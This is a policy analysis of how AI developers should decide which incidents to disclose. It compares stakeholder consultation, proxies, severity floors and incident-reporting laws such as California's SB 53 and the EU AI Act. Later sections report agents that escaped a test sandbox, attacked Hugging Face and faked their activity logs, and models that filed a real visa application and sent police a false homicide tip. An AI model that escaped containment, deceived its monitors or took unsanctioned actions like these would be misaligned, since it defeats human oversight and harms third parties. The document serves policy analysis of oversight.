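A company typically lists topics such as privacy, wages and water use, and asks customers, employees, suppliers and investors to score each one. It may also interview a smaller group, such as union officials or community leaders. It then averages the scores and plots them on a chart, such as the materiality matrix that GRI dropped in 2021.

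Huq and Mohammadrezaei (2025) review 39 studies of materiality in sustainability reporting and describe several more elaborate methods. Hsu and colleagues give each issue three scores: the percentage of stakeholders concerned about it, how concerned they are, and how much it matters to the company's strategic communication. Multiplying the scores gives the issue's priority. In a method by Calabrese and colleagues, managers compare issues from GRI's guidelines in pairs, without involving outsiders. Huq and Mohammadrezaei found that researchers developed the vast majority of such measures without engaging stakeholders, but this finding is about academic methods and doesn't show how often companies consult stakeholders.

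GRI sets a higher standard. It advises companies to consult people directly, allow for language barriers and power imbalances, protect participants from reprisals, and prioritize the people they affect most severely.

One purpose of consultation is to gather facts about harm. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (United Nations, 2012) gives the example of managers who change a factory's shift hours for sensible reasons without realising how this affects women with children to look after.

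Another is a judgement of how much the harm matters. The same guide describes a company that damages land an indigenous community owns but doesn't farm. Both sides agree on what happened to the land, but the company sees a minor loss of property that it can compensate for with money or other land. To the community, the loss may be far greater because of the land's place in its culture and beliefs.

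Consultation can also make a decision more legitimate. People have a claim to be heard about harm that affects them, even if they tell the company nothing new. The United Nations warns that a company that leaves all contact with them to outside experts loses the chance to build trust.

In the public comments that GRI (2021) collected on its draft, the software firm Datamaran objected that the text practically equated identifying impacts with consulting stakeholders, and asked for a clear distinction between consultation and gathering information. This distinction is useful for AI incidents because a developer can often gather facts about people it cannot consult.

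### Users who have not arrived yet

Suppose one million people use a model today and another 99 million will start using it within a year. Even if every current user answered a survey honestly, it would reach only 1% of the people who will have used the model by then. It would also miss third parties, the people a system harms who neither built nor used it.

The million present users are not a random sample of the eventual 100 million. They came first, perhaps because they are programmers or enjoy trying new technology. A sample of 1% would be large enough if it were representative, since pollsters can learn a lot about a country from a thousand well-chosen people. But if 2% of present users ask the model about medicine doses and 20% of later users will, a developer relying on a survey of present users would expect two million people to ask for such advice, when almost 20 million would.

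The developer could survey the general public instead, since most of next year's users are alive today. But people who have never used a model may not know what they would ask it or how much they would trust the answers. And nobody can survey the people who will use AI systems in 50 years but have not yet been born.

### Third parties nobody can identify in advance

The developer of a voice-cloning tool can usually contact its users, but it cannot identify in advance the people whom criminals will defraud with the tool. Suppose it expects 500 people to lose their savings this way next year in a country with 50 million adults, or one adult in 100,000. The developer would have to survey 100,000 adults at random to expect to reach one of them, and that person would not know they were going to be defrauded.

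Some third parties are easy to find after harm occurs. Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's security test, could describe the breach in detail. But a pensioner who lost her savings to a scam that used a cloned voice probably doesn't know which company's model produced the voice, and the developer may not know she exists.

### Asking about an incident discloses it

A developer that has kept an incident to itself has to disclose it to members of the public in order to ask them whether it is important enough to disclose. They can't judge the incident without knowing what happened, and the developer can't take the information back if they decide the incident was trivial.

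The developer could avoid the circularity by asking a vaguer question, such as how important "model security" is on a scale from 1 to 5, but the answers would not be about the incident. An average of 4.2 would not help it decide whether to announce that an agent had escaped its test environment.

The developer might also mistake silence for a lack of concern. Under the method of Hsu and colleagues, an incident unknown to outsiders would get the lowest scores for two of the three factors, however dangerous it was. A lack of protest is poor evidence that a harm is immaterial. EFRAG's *IG1*, its guidance on the 2023 version of the ESRS, gives the example of an oil and gas company that fails to consult indigenous people, or reach an agreement with them, about using their land and relocating them. The company expects no protests, but the impact is still material.

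Outsiders who check a finished report face the same difficulty. An expert who knows the industry can notice that a company has left out a whole topic, such as fraud, but cannot tell when it has left out an incident.

The developer could partly solve this problem by describing the incident to ten outsiders who have signed a non-disclosure agreement. However, the outsiders couldn't ask anyone else for an opinion, and if they wanted the incident published and the developer refused, they couldn't disclose that disagreement either.

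### Harms that give nobody a distinct claim

GRI accepts that when a harm is collective, a company may be unable to engage broadly with the people affected. Its examples are corruption, which harms the whole population of a place, and greenhouse gas emissions, which contribute to harm across borders.

AI can cause similar harm. Suppose 10 million voters ask a chatbot about an election, and its slanted answers persuade one in 200 of them, or 50,000 people, to switch from one candidate to the other. Each switch moves the margin by two votes, so the total change is 100,000 votes, which could decide a close election. Yet a random survey of 1,000 of these voters would include only about five who had switched, and they might honestly answer that the chatbot had done them no harm.

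In this case, the harm is to the election, and people who never used the chatbot share it equally. Even if the developer fully informed and consulted every user, their answers would understate the damage. Nobody has a separate loss to complain about, which may be one reason companies had warned investors about the relevant risk for only 2% of harms to society.

### What GRI and the United Nations suggest instead

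GRI counts people who are "unable to articulate their views (e.g., future generations)" as stakeholders. A company may consult credible representatives or proxy organisations, such as trade unions and non-governmental organisations, when a harm is collective or involves very many people, or when talking to individuals could undermine their rights. For example, a company considering closing a factory may need to talk to the union, because bargaining with workers one by one could weaken their right to bargain together. Where direct consultation is impossible, GRI says the company should consider alternatives such as consulting independent experts, including national human rights institutions, environmental defenders and other members of civil society.

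Much of this comes from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which GRI cites. Under the commentary on Principle 18, companies should consult potentially affected people directly or, where they can't, consider "reasonable alternatives" such as consulting independent experts, human rights defenders and others from civil society. GRI uses almost the same words, but also refers to future generations and collective harm, which the commentary does not cover. The commentary focuses on a company's effects on particular people in a particular setting. This approach suits a mine or a factory better than a general-purpose model, because the people a model affects don't all live near a site the developer can visit.

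The UN Guiding Principles were written to help companies prevent and repair harm, while GRI uses consultation to help decide what to publish. Principle 21 does deal with publication, however, and two of its provisions suit AI incidents. First, companies should be ready to explain how they deal with harm, particularly when concerns are raised "by or on behalf of affected stakeholders", so a proxy can ask for an explanation. Second, a company whose operations pose a risk of severe harm to human rights should report formally on how it addresses that risk. This second provision depends only on severity, so it applies even if nobody has complained.

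### Nature as a silent stakeholder

Nature can't be consulted either, and under EFRAG's *ESRS 1* (2026), the general part of the revised European standards, a company may treat it as "a silent affected stakeholder". The 2023 version also said that companies could support their assessment with ecological data and data on the conservation of species, according to EFRAG's *ESRS 1 General Requirements Log of Amendments* (2025). The revised text omits that sentence, but this probably makes little difference because EFRAG still lists scientific data and expert advice among the usual sources.

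A developer could treat future users in much the same way. Just as a company that pollutes a river counts the dead fish, a developer could use test results, hospital records and complaints about similar products to estimate what a fault will do to people who haven't yet encountered it. EFRAG's guidance also lets a company conclude that some environmental impacts are material without analysing them in depth, if scientists already agree that such impacts are severe. Doctors would agree that a tenfold overdose is severe, but there is much less agreement about what years of conversation with an AI companion do to a teenager.

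Unlike fish, future users will have opinions about what a company should publish, and they will probably disagree with one another. This limits the comparison, because data can substitute for their knowledge of the harm but not for their views about it.

Europe has made consultation less important. Engagement with affected people was "central" to the materiality assessment in the 2023 standards, but is "a key input" in the revised text. A company can now reuse what it learned from any ordinary due diligence it does, without a separate consultation. EFRAG's text adds that civil society, non-governmental organisations and trade unions "can be proxies for affected stakeholders". A provisional agreement of December 2025 on the EU's separate due diligence directive also narrowed the definition of a stakeholder and cut the number of processes that require engagement from five to three, according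 to *Breakdown* (2025), an analysis of the amendments.

The European industry group ERT wanted to go further. Its *ESRS challenges and improvement proposals* (2026) would have limited the recognised readers of sustainability reports to those who contribute to a company or are directly affected by it. It listed investors, employees, customers, suppliers and directly affected local communities. An organisation representing people AI might harm in future would have had no obvious place on that list. The final standards still name civil society and non-governmental organisations as readers.

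### Six substitutes compared

The standards' suggestions are not the only options. A rule for AI incidents could use any of six substitutes for direct consultation, and each deals with a different set of difficulties:

| Substitute | Future users | Unknown third parties | Undisclosed incidents | Collective harms | Who chooses the substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil society organisations | Partly | Partly | Only in confidence | Yes | Usually the developer |
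| Experts | For facts | For facts | Only in confidence | For facts | Usually the developer |
| Citizens' panels | Partly | Partly | Only in confidence | Yes | A lottery, but the organiser sets the questions |
| Advance consultation on types of incident | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Participants usually choose themselves |
| Severity floors | For grave harm | For grave harm | Yes | Only with a special trigger | Nobody, once the rule exists |
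| A public authority | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Lawmakers |

### Civil society organisations

A patients' organisation can speak for the people a chatbot might injure before anyone knows who they are, because it knows how patients behave when they can't reach a doctor. Similarly, an election watchdog can object to slanted answers even though no individual voter has a claim. These organisations can't judge an incident they haven't heard about, but a developer could brief a few of them in confidence.

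The United Nations says that a proxy should "legitimately" convey the actual or likely views of the people affected, which is a demanding condition. A trade union can often meet it because its members can vote out their leaders, but future generations have no such control over a group that claims to speak for them. A developer that chooses its own proxy will also be tempted to consult a charity it funds rather than a campaign group that wants it shut down. It would be safer to let the organisations in a field nominate their own representative.

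There is little evidence on how well proxies work. In a study that Huq and Mohammadrezaei summarise, Whitehead used documents as proxies to identify the material issues for New Zealand's wine industry. The 13 documents represented scientific, regulatory, consumer, societal and industry perspectives, and natural capital came out as the most material issue. The method is cheap, and a critic can repeat it with different documents. But documents contain only the concerns that people have already written down, so they would be of little help with a new kind of AI failure. Huq and Mohammadrezaei also warn that measures meant to identify material issues in advance generally lack external validity, so a method that works for wine may not work elsewhere.

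### Experts

Experts are the natural substitute for the affected people on questions of fact. Without finding those people, an epidemiologist can estimate how many patients a wrong dose will injure, and a political scientist can estimate how many votes slanted answers might move. Experts may assess collective harms better than consultation would, because the damage is visible only in the total.

Experts have less authority on whether a harm matters. Da-Strategy, a Russian consultancy, said in its comments on GRI's draft that experts are "the people of the knowledge, not of the interest". It feared that companies would manipulate experts to get the answers they wanted. This fear is reasonable if the developer picks the experts, pays them and decides what they see.

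In an experiment covered in Huq and Mohammadrezaei's review, Moroney and Trotman had 82 auditors from three of the Big Four accounting firms judge the materiality of financial and water disclosures. The auditors' judgements of the two differed significantly, and the difference was greater when the company did not risk breaching a contract. The auditors seem to have been influenced by what was at stake for the company, even though the water disclosures also concerned the community. Safety researchers might behave differently, but an expert used to thinking about a company's risks could apply the investor test without noticing.

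### Citizens' panels

A citizens' panel is a group chosen by lot to hear evidence and discuss it before giving a judgement. It suits collective harms because its members can ask what an event did to the country instead of to them. A panel drawn from the general public would also include both future users of the system and people who will never use it.

A random panel may miss the people most at risk. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a panel of 100 will contain one of its members on average, but has a 37% chance of containing none. GRI wants companies to give priority to the most severely affected, so the organiser would have to add such people deliberately, which would give the organiser some control over the result. The organiser also writes the questions and chooses the witnesses.

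A panel is too slow to decide whether a developer should warn the public this week. It could instead review in confidence a sample of the past year's unpublished incidents and judge which ones the public should have heard about. That would show whether the threshold was too high, as long as someone other than the developer drew the sample. Neither GRI nor the United Nations mentions panels among the alternatives to direct consultation, so a developer would find little guidance in the standards on running one.

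### Consulting before anything happens

Asking people whether an incident should be disclosed reveals the incident to them. A developer can avoid this by asking about types of incident before any of them occur. For example, it could ask, "If a chatbot's advice puts one person in hospital, should the company have to tell the public?" People who answer don't know whether they will be the patient, another user or a shareholder, which may make their answers fairer.

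Standard setters already consult in this way. GRI took comments on its draft for three months in 2020. The European Commission invited comments on the revised ESRS for four weeks in May and June 2026 and received 453 responses. Consulting on rules is therefore practical, but the participants choose themselves and may not be representative. Many of the comments on GRI's material topics came from consultants and companies, which have the time and motive to read a draft standard. A regulator would have to seek out patients, fraud victims and people who don't use AI.

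Consultation can produce a good proposal that the final rule leaves out. In its comments to GRI, the Danish Institute for Human Rights recommended that companies always prioritise severe human rights impacts for reporting, so that no company's threshold could exclude them, but the final standard still lets each company set its own threshold.

People can also answer only about incidents that someone has thought of, and they may answer differently when a real patient is in hospital. A regulator should therefore repeat the consultation every year or two, using incidents that have since become public.

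### Floors that need no consultation

A severity floor, such as a rule that any death or hospital admission must be disclosed, removes the circularity because the developer doesn't need to ask anyone whether to disclose. It also protects future users and third parties from grave harm as well as it protects present users, because it applies whoever the victim is. A floor is easiest to justify for harms that almost everybody considers serious. Mandatory reporting in other industries already relies on such floors.

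But a floor works only if someone discovers the harm, and its wording can make discovery harder. The European Commission specified that companies have to report only "substantiated verified" human rights incidents under the revised ESRS, which protects them from having to publish false accusations. The same standard applied to AI could exclude the defrauded pensioner, who can prove that she lost her money but not which model cloned the voice. A good reason to connect the harm to the developer's system should therefore be enough to require disclosure.

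Disclosure floors based on deaths and injuries also miss collective harms, which need their own triggers. A rule could require disclosure whenever a chatbot gives more than 100,000 people the same false information about how to vote. The number would be arbitrary, but lawmakers could debate it before an election, when nobody knows which party would benefit.

### A public authority

An authority that receives confidential reports can decide on the public's behalf whether to publish them. Because it hears from several developers, it can also notice collective harms. Since lawmakers set it up, a developer can't replace it with a friendlier one.

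The evidence is better for authorities than for the other substitutes. The record of mandatory reporting in hospitals and on the roads suggests that authorities can find out about incidents that would otherwise stay hidden, but it doesn't show that they are good at choosing which ones to publish.

An authority also represents some people better than others. If 90 million of the 99 million new users live abroad, those 90 million have no vote in the country whose officials decide whether to warn them. Officials may want to protect an important domestic company or avoid embarrassment over their own failure to act. The authority should therefore have to publish its criteria and, later, its reasons for keeping serious incidents confidential.

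### Who decides if nobody is consulted

Ordinary consultation already leaves the developer with most of the power. The developer decides whom to survey, which topics to list and what to do with the answers, and the questionnaire never includes undisclosed incidents. A floor set by lawmakers would give the developer less discretion than a survey does. This weakens the objection that substitutes for consultation hand the decision to experts or to the developer, when consultation was supposed to give other people a say.

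The objection has more force when people disagree about how serious a harm is, as they did over the indigenous community's land. If an update wipes a companion chatbot's memory, engineers may record a minor loss of data, while some users feel they have lost a friend. No measurement can settle which description is right, and an expert who has never used such a chatbot could easily misjudge it. But these users exist, they know what happened, and the developer can contact them, so it has no reason to use a proxy.

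Supplying facts is the easiest of the three functions of consultation to replace. Tests, medical records and experts can often establish what happened, sometimes better than the victims could. Victims still notice things that no test measures, so the developer needs to give them a way to complain.

Other methods can only partly replace the affected people's own judgement of how much a harm matters. A minimum standard for disclosure can cover deaths, because hardly anyone would dispute that a death matters. Panels and advance consultation can help with collective harms and with types of incident that people can imagine. When the seriousness of a harm depends on the victim's culture or attachments, the developer has to ask the people concerned, even if it can do so only after disclosing the incident.

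Legitimacy is the hardest part of consultation to replace, because a proxy can't consent for people who never appointed it. A rule that lawmakers have debated in public has some legitimacy, but this comes from voters and doesn't extend to people in other countries or those not yet born. At most, a rule can give them a chance to challenge it later, which requires the developer to keep records of the incidents it didn't publish and its reasons for not publishing them.

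Once a developer has published a first notice, it can consult the people affected properly because it no longer has a secret to protect. People who recognise their own experience in the notice can come forward and help the developer correct its estimate of the harm. If the developer already knows who the victim is, it should speak to her before publishing. The United Nations' principles require that a company's communications do not put affected people at risk, and an account of a rare injury could identify a patient even without her name. She should have a say in which details of her illness the developer makes public, though she should not be able to stop it from warning others about a dangerous fault.

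## Comparing the threshold with incident reporting law

Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have already set thresholds for reporting AI incidents. Their laws mostly list the events a developer must report, so staff don't have to consult anyone or rank one harm against another. But the lists are short, and California's did not cover the most prominent AI incident of 2026.

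### California's four critical safety incidents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Some of its duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but the duty to report incidents does not depend on revenue. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

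- **Model weights:** someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophic risk:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** a loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out does not count.

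A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft.

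The hypothetical dosing incident almost certainly falls outside this list. The chatbot did not deceive its developer, and giving bad advice is not what people ordinarily mean by a loss of control. Even if the advice had killed 1,000 people, it would not fit the definition of catastrophic risk, because wrong medical advice is not one of the three kinds of conduct the definition covers. A severity floor based on deaths and hospital admissions would cover the incident.

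SB 53 was deliberately narrow. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and a committee analysis from the California Assembly describes SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch". It was meant to produce evidence about catastrophes, and one can reasonably argue that other laws should deal with ordinary injuries from products. California's whistleblower rules use a slightly broader definition. In Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, the category for model weights also covers thefts that damage only property.

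A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be very short. Under the codified text on CounselStack, a legal database, it must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model.

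Developers submit these reports confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Cal OES may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From 2027 it must also produce an anonymized annual summary, so readers may learn how many incidents occurred but not which developers were responsible.

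### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the beginning of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes the two laws' definition of a critical safety incident as essentially California's, but they require reports within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
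|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Any of the four critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life or of serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Essentially the same four incidents | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office |

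The EU's AI Act has a broader trigger. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report incidents that lead to death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property. The dosing incident would probably qualify because of the hospital cases. The Act doesn't set a number of days for reporting. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, allows two days for a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health.

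A shorter deadline speeds up reports without increasing the number of incidents that must be reported. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and that it did so by emailing a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during another laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Fischer and Presta find that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition of an incident in the state laws, so a 72-hour deadline would not clearly have applied to either case.

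These laws also largely let developers decide whether to make incidents public. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July that no law in force required developers to tell the public about such incidents, although California requires hacked companies to reveal data breaches. A developer whose agent breaks into another company may therefore not have to announce it, even though a hospital may have to announce a leak of patient records.

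### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to KQED, it turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment without general internet access. The agents ran on at least two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. They escaped the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face instead of solving the tasks as intended. They had inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the test answers. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to attack a real company.

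Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, and both companies disclosed it in July. OpenAI then let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the two organisations reported in late August that about 1,200 agents had found a message board where they could communicate, and that 700 of them joined the attack. They also reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

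Although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, it let the investigators examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had protected its systems, investigated the breach or repaired the damage. Readers therefore learned much more about the agents than about the company.

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. California's attorney general has announced his own investigation.

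OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Commentators disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach. Fischer and Presta think the AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably excludes a breach that caused no death, injury or comparably serious harm. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the breach reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

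On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring developers to disclose such attacks. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had supported only after the governor signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could get past another party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The legislative session was by then in its final days, and on 30 November Fischer and Presta still described California's definition as narrow.

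Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, argues that stricter rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford the staff and monitoring technology (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). This is a fair concern about requirements for continuous monitoring and stronger cybersecurity, but a much weaker objection to a duty to report, because a short notice costs little compared with training a frontier model.

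### Testing the breach for materiality

OpenAI had no public shareholders, but one can still ask whether a reasonable investor would have cared about the breach. The direct damage seems to have been small, but OpenAI said that improving the security of its training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", which an investor would probably want to know. The breach may therefore pass the investor test, but partly because OpenAI responded to it. A developer that only closed the escape route would have less to tell its investors, although its agents would be more dangerous.

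The breach easily passes the stakeholder test in GRI's 2016 definition because it influenced decisions by Hugging Face, legislators and the attorney general. But nearly all of that influence followed the July disclosures, so the test would have missed a breach that nobody disclosed.

Under the impact test, disclosure of the breach depends on whether the developer grades the actual or the potential harm. The actual harm was limited and mostly repairable, so a developer that published only deaths, hospital admissions and comparably grave harm could leave the breach out. The potential harm was much worse, because agents that attack a company without instructions might also attack a hospital. A developer that graded potential harm by its severity would have to disclose the breach even if it thought a hospital attack unlikely.

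SB 53 mostly asks about actual harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the statute's definition in July, before METR and Redwood Research had reported. With the later evidence added, the result looks like this:

| What SB 53 requires | Did the breach meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Access to or theft of model weights, causing death or injury | No | The breach injured nobody |
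| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Almost certainly not | An autonomous cyberattack is the right kind of conduct, but the damage was far too small |
| Loss of control, causing death or injury | No | OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody suffered an injury |
| Deception: the model deceives its developer... | Probably | The agents faked parts of their logs |
| ...to subvert its controls or monitoring... | Probably | They left the sandbox, and false logs make monitoring harder |
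| ...outside an evaluation designed to bring this out... | Arguably | The evaluation tested hacking, not deception |
| ...and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful | The damage was limited, though the agents attacked a real company on their own |

The breach had to meet all four parts of the deception category to qualify. The exclusion in SB 53 covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have been testing for that. KQED described the exclusion too broadly when it wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

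Arnold and Llerena thought the last part would be the hardest to satisfy, because a breach with little financial damage and no injuries is far less severe than mass casualties. That is probably the best reading of the statute. Oddly, though, the only category that doesn't require actual harm still gives so much weight to the absence of harm. The agents showed they could carry out a cyberattack without human oversight, which is one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, so an official who took potential severity seriously could have decided the other way.

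### Reporting before the facts are known

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that SB 53 makes the duty to report depend on facts that often only an investigation can establish. When they wrote, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The public learned about the false logs in late August, more than two weeks after the state had said its threshold was not met, and only because OpenAI had let investigators in. Incident reports are supposed to produce this kind of information, so a law defeats its purpose if it requires a report only once the developer already has it.

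The problem is worse when the developer has little interest in finding out. If a report is due only after staff establish that a model deceived them, they can avoid the duty by not examining the logs. A trigger such as "an agent reached a system outside the test environment" is easier to apply on the first day, because staff need to know only what the agent reached, not why.

Arnold and Llerena suggest that lawmakers instead ask what information would most change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They would include events that are unexpected, indicate advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, or reveal failures of safety and security. They also want model theft and loss of control to be reportable even when no harm follows. The Hugging Face breach meets all three criteria for informative events, regardless of what the agents' logs contained.

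Arnold and Llerena's question resembles the "total mix" standard for investors, applied to what the government and the public know. Under both, information that is already known counts for less. Arnold and Llerena accept this, and expect some kinds of events to become less important to report once people understand them.

Arnold and Llerena's question works for near misses but is a poor test for injuries. If a chatbot gives the same wrong dose to a tenth patient, researchers may learn nothing from the case, but the patient is as ill as the first one. An impact test would count both patients equally. It therefore makes sense to use their question for events that matter mainly for what they reveal, and to keep a severity floor for events that hurt people.

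The question also requires the developer to judge what would surprise other people, and a developer that has seen an agent escape ten times in private may no longer find it surprising. Arnold and Llerena want to give a regulator limited power to write more detailed rules, so that the developer would not have to answer the question alone. They would require little in the initial report, particularly while staff are still containing the incident, and ask for details later. The many details they list include how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long the developer took to detect the breach, and whether earlier incidents should have warned it. SB 53 does not require a report to include any of these.

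### What GovAI and Carnegie recommend

GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, makes seven recommendations, two of which would lower the threshold by requiring developers to report near misses and by covering incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Together, these two changes would make the Hugging Face breach reportable without proof of deception.

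Four of GovAI's recommendations deal with what happens around a report:

- Independent investigators should examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
- It should be easier to trace an agent to its developer.
- Rules should specify which data developers must preserve.
- Developers should have to plan repairs, with checks that they carry them out, and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

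GovAI's remaining recommendation is to try out safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly.

The case for making AI agents easier to trace to their developers is strong, because a developer can't apply a disclosure threshold to an agent's actions if it doesn't recognise the agent as its own.

GovAI's condition that an incident be "sufficiently serious" for an independent investigation again requires a judgment about materiality. An official could apply GRI's three characteristics of severity to the harm or, for a near miss, to the harm that would have occurred had it gone differently. Since the developer would already have reported the event, the authorities would still know about it even if the official underrated its severity and no investigation followed.

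The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published its advice on SB 53 in November. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) calls the law a critical first step and says California must ensure that "sufficient information on serious incidents" reaches the government. The report supports letting companies design their own safety practices as long as public bodies can check what they claim. It also warns that AI changes so quickly that a rule made too early may lock in the wrong policy, but that waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm.

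Lawmakers who list reportable incidents must either predict which ones will matter or wait for them to happen. The lawmakers who wrote California's SB 53 in 2025 tried to anticipate the worst cases, but within a year the best-documented incident was one their list did not cover. If they had waited for such a case before passing a law, California would have had no office to receive incident reports in July 2026.

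### The White House demand

Anthropic's disclosures led the federal government to make a much broader demand. Besides the visa applications, one from May and 19 from August, the company reported that a model had sent a false tip about a homicide to Philadelphia police. The company discovered the incidents in late September and published an account on 9 October.

That day the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They called the process "not optional" (full statement in Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The task force also told Anthropic that it expected the company to be fully transparent with the public and the organisations involved, which goes further than the confidential reports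 California requires.

However, the statement did not define an incident or specify the consequences of failing to report one. "Incidents involving their models" could include every wrong answer a chatbot gives. Reporting all of these would flood officials with trivial reports, so in practice each developer would have to decide what counts. The demand could therefore leave developers with more discretion than SB 53 does, even though it sounds much stricter.

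Part of the problem is when the reporting period starts. According to Hoefer, the false tip reached the Philadelphia police in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the department heard about it in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months. But most of that time passed before Anthropic knew, so a deadline of 72 hours from discovery would have cut only the last part of the delay. The rest depends on how well a developer monitors its models, which a reporting deadline alone does little to improve.

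The federal government began to fill in the missing definitions within a week. At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for reports. The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government and sharing information publicly. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures.

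Hoefer points out that a control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. The guidance also includes near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. It would cover many events that SB 53 covers only if they involve deception or an injury. But if a criminal tricks an agent into misbehaving, the result is not a control incident, because someone directed the agent. A different rule would have to cover victims of fraud and other misuse.

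The demand had not become law by 30 November, when Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal statute clearly required companies to report breakouts. Before the demand, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported that the administration's framework for overseeing advanced models contained no process for public incident reports, and that Congress had not settled what counts as an incident. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website, reported in mid-November that the task force now wanted agencies to limit companies' liability for a year to encourage voluntary reports. If that is right, the administration went from demanding reports to encouraging voluntary ones in about five weeks.

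### Lists and judgement

The advantage of a list is that everyone can know in advance what it requires. If a law names "any death connected to the system", staff can apply it on the day they learn of a death, and a court can later decide whether they did. It is harder to predict what a rule about "material incidents" covers. A developer might decide in good faith that an incident is not material, keep it confidential, and learn two years later that a judge disagrees. It seems unfair to fine a company heavily for losing an argument about a vague word. An unscrupulous developer can also exploit that vagueness, as American carmakers did with safety defects.

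The argument for relying on judgement is that nobody can list everything that might go wrong with a new technology. In 2025, it would have been hard to write a category for a model that can't find its practice form and files a real visa application instead. Even a long list goes out of date once models gain new abilities.

The same few incidents give very different results under the existing definitions and the impact test. Only the first answer about the Hugging Face breach comes from an official; most of the others are inferences from the definitions:

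| Incident | SB 53 | EU AI Act | Federal "control incident" | Impact test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | No, according to California | Disputed | Yes | Yes for potential harm, doubtful for actual harm |
| Visa applications | No | Probably not | Very probably | Doubtful |
| False homicide tip | No | Probably not | Very probably | Doubtful, unless it endangered an innocent person |
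| Dosing incident | No | Probably | No | Very probably |

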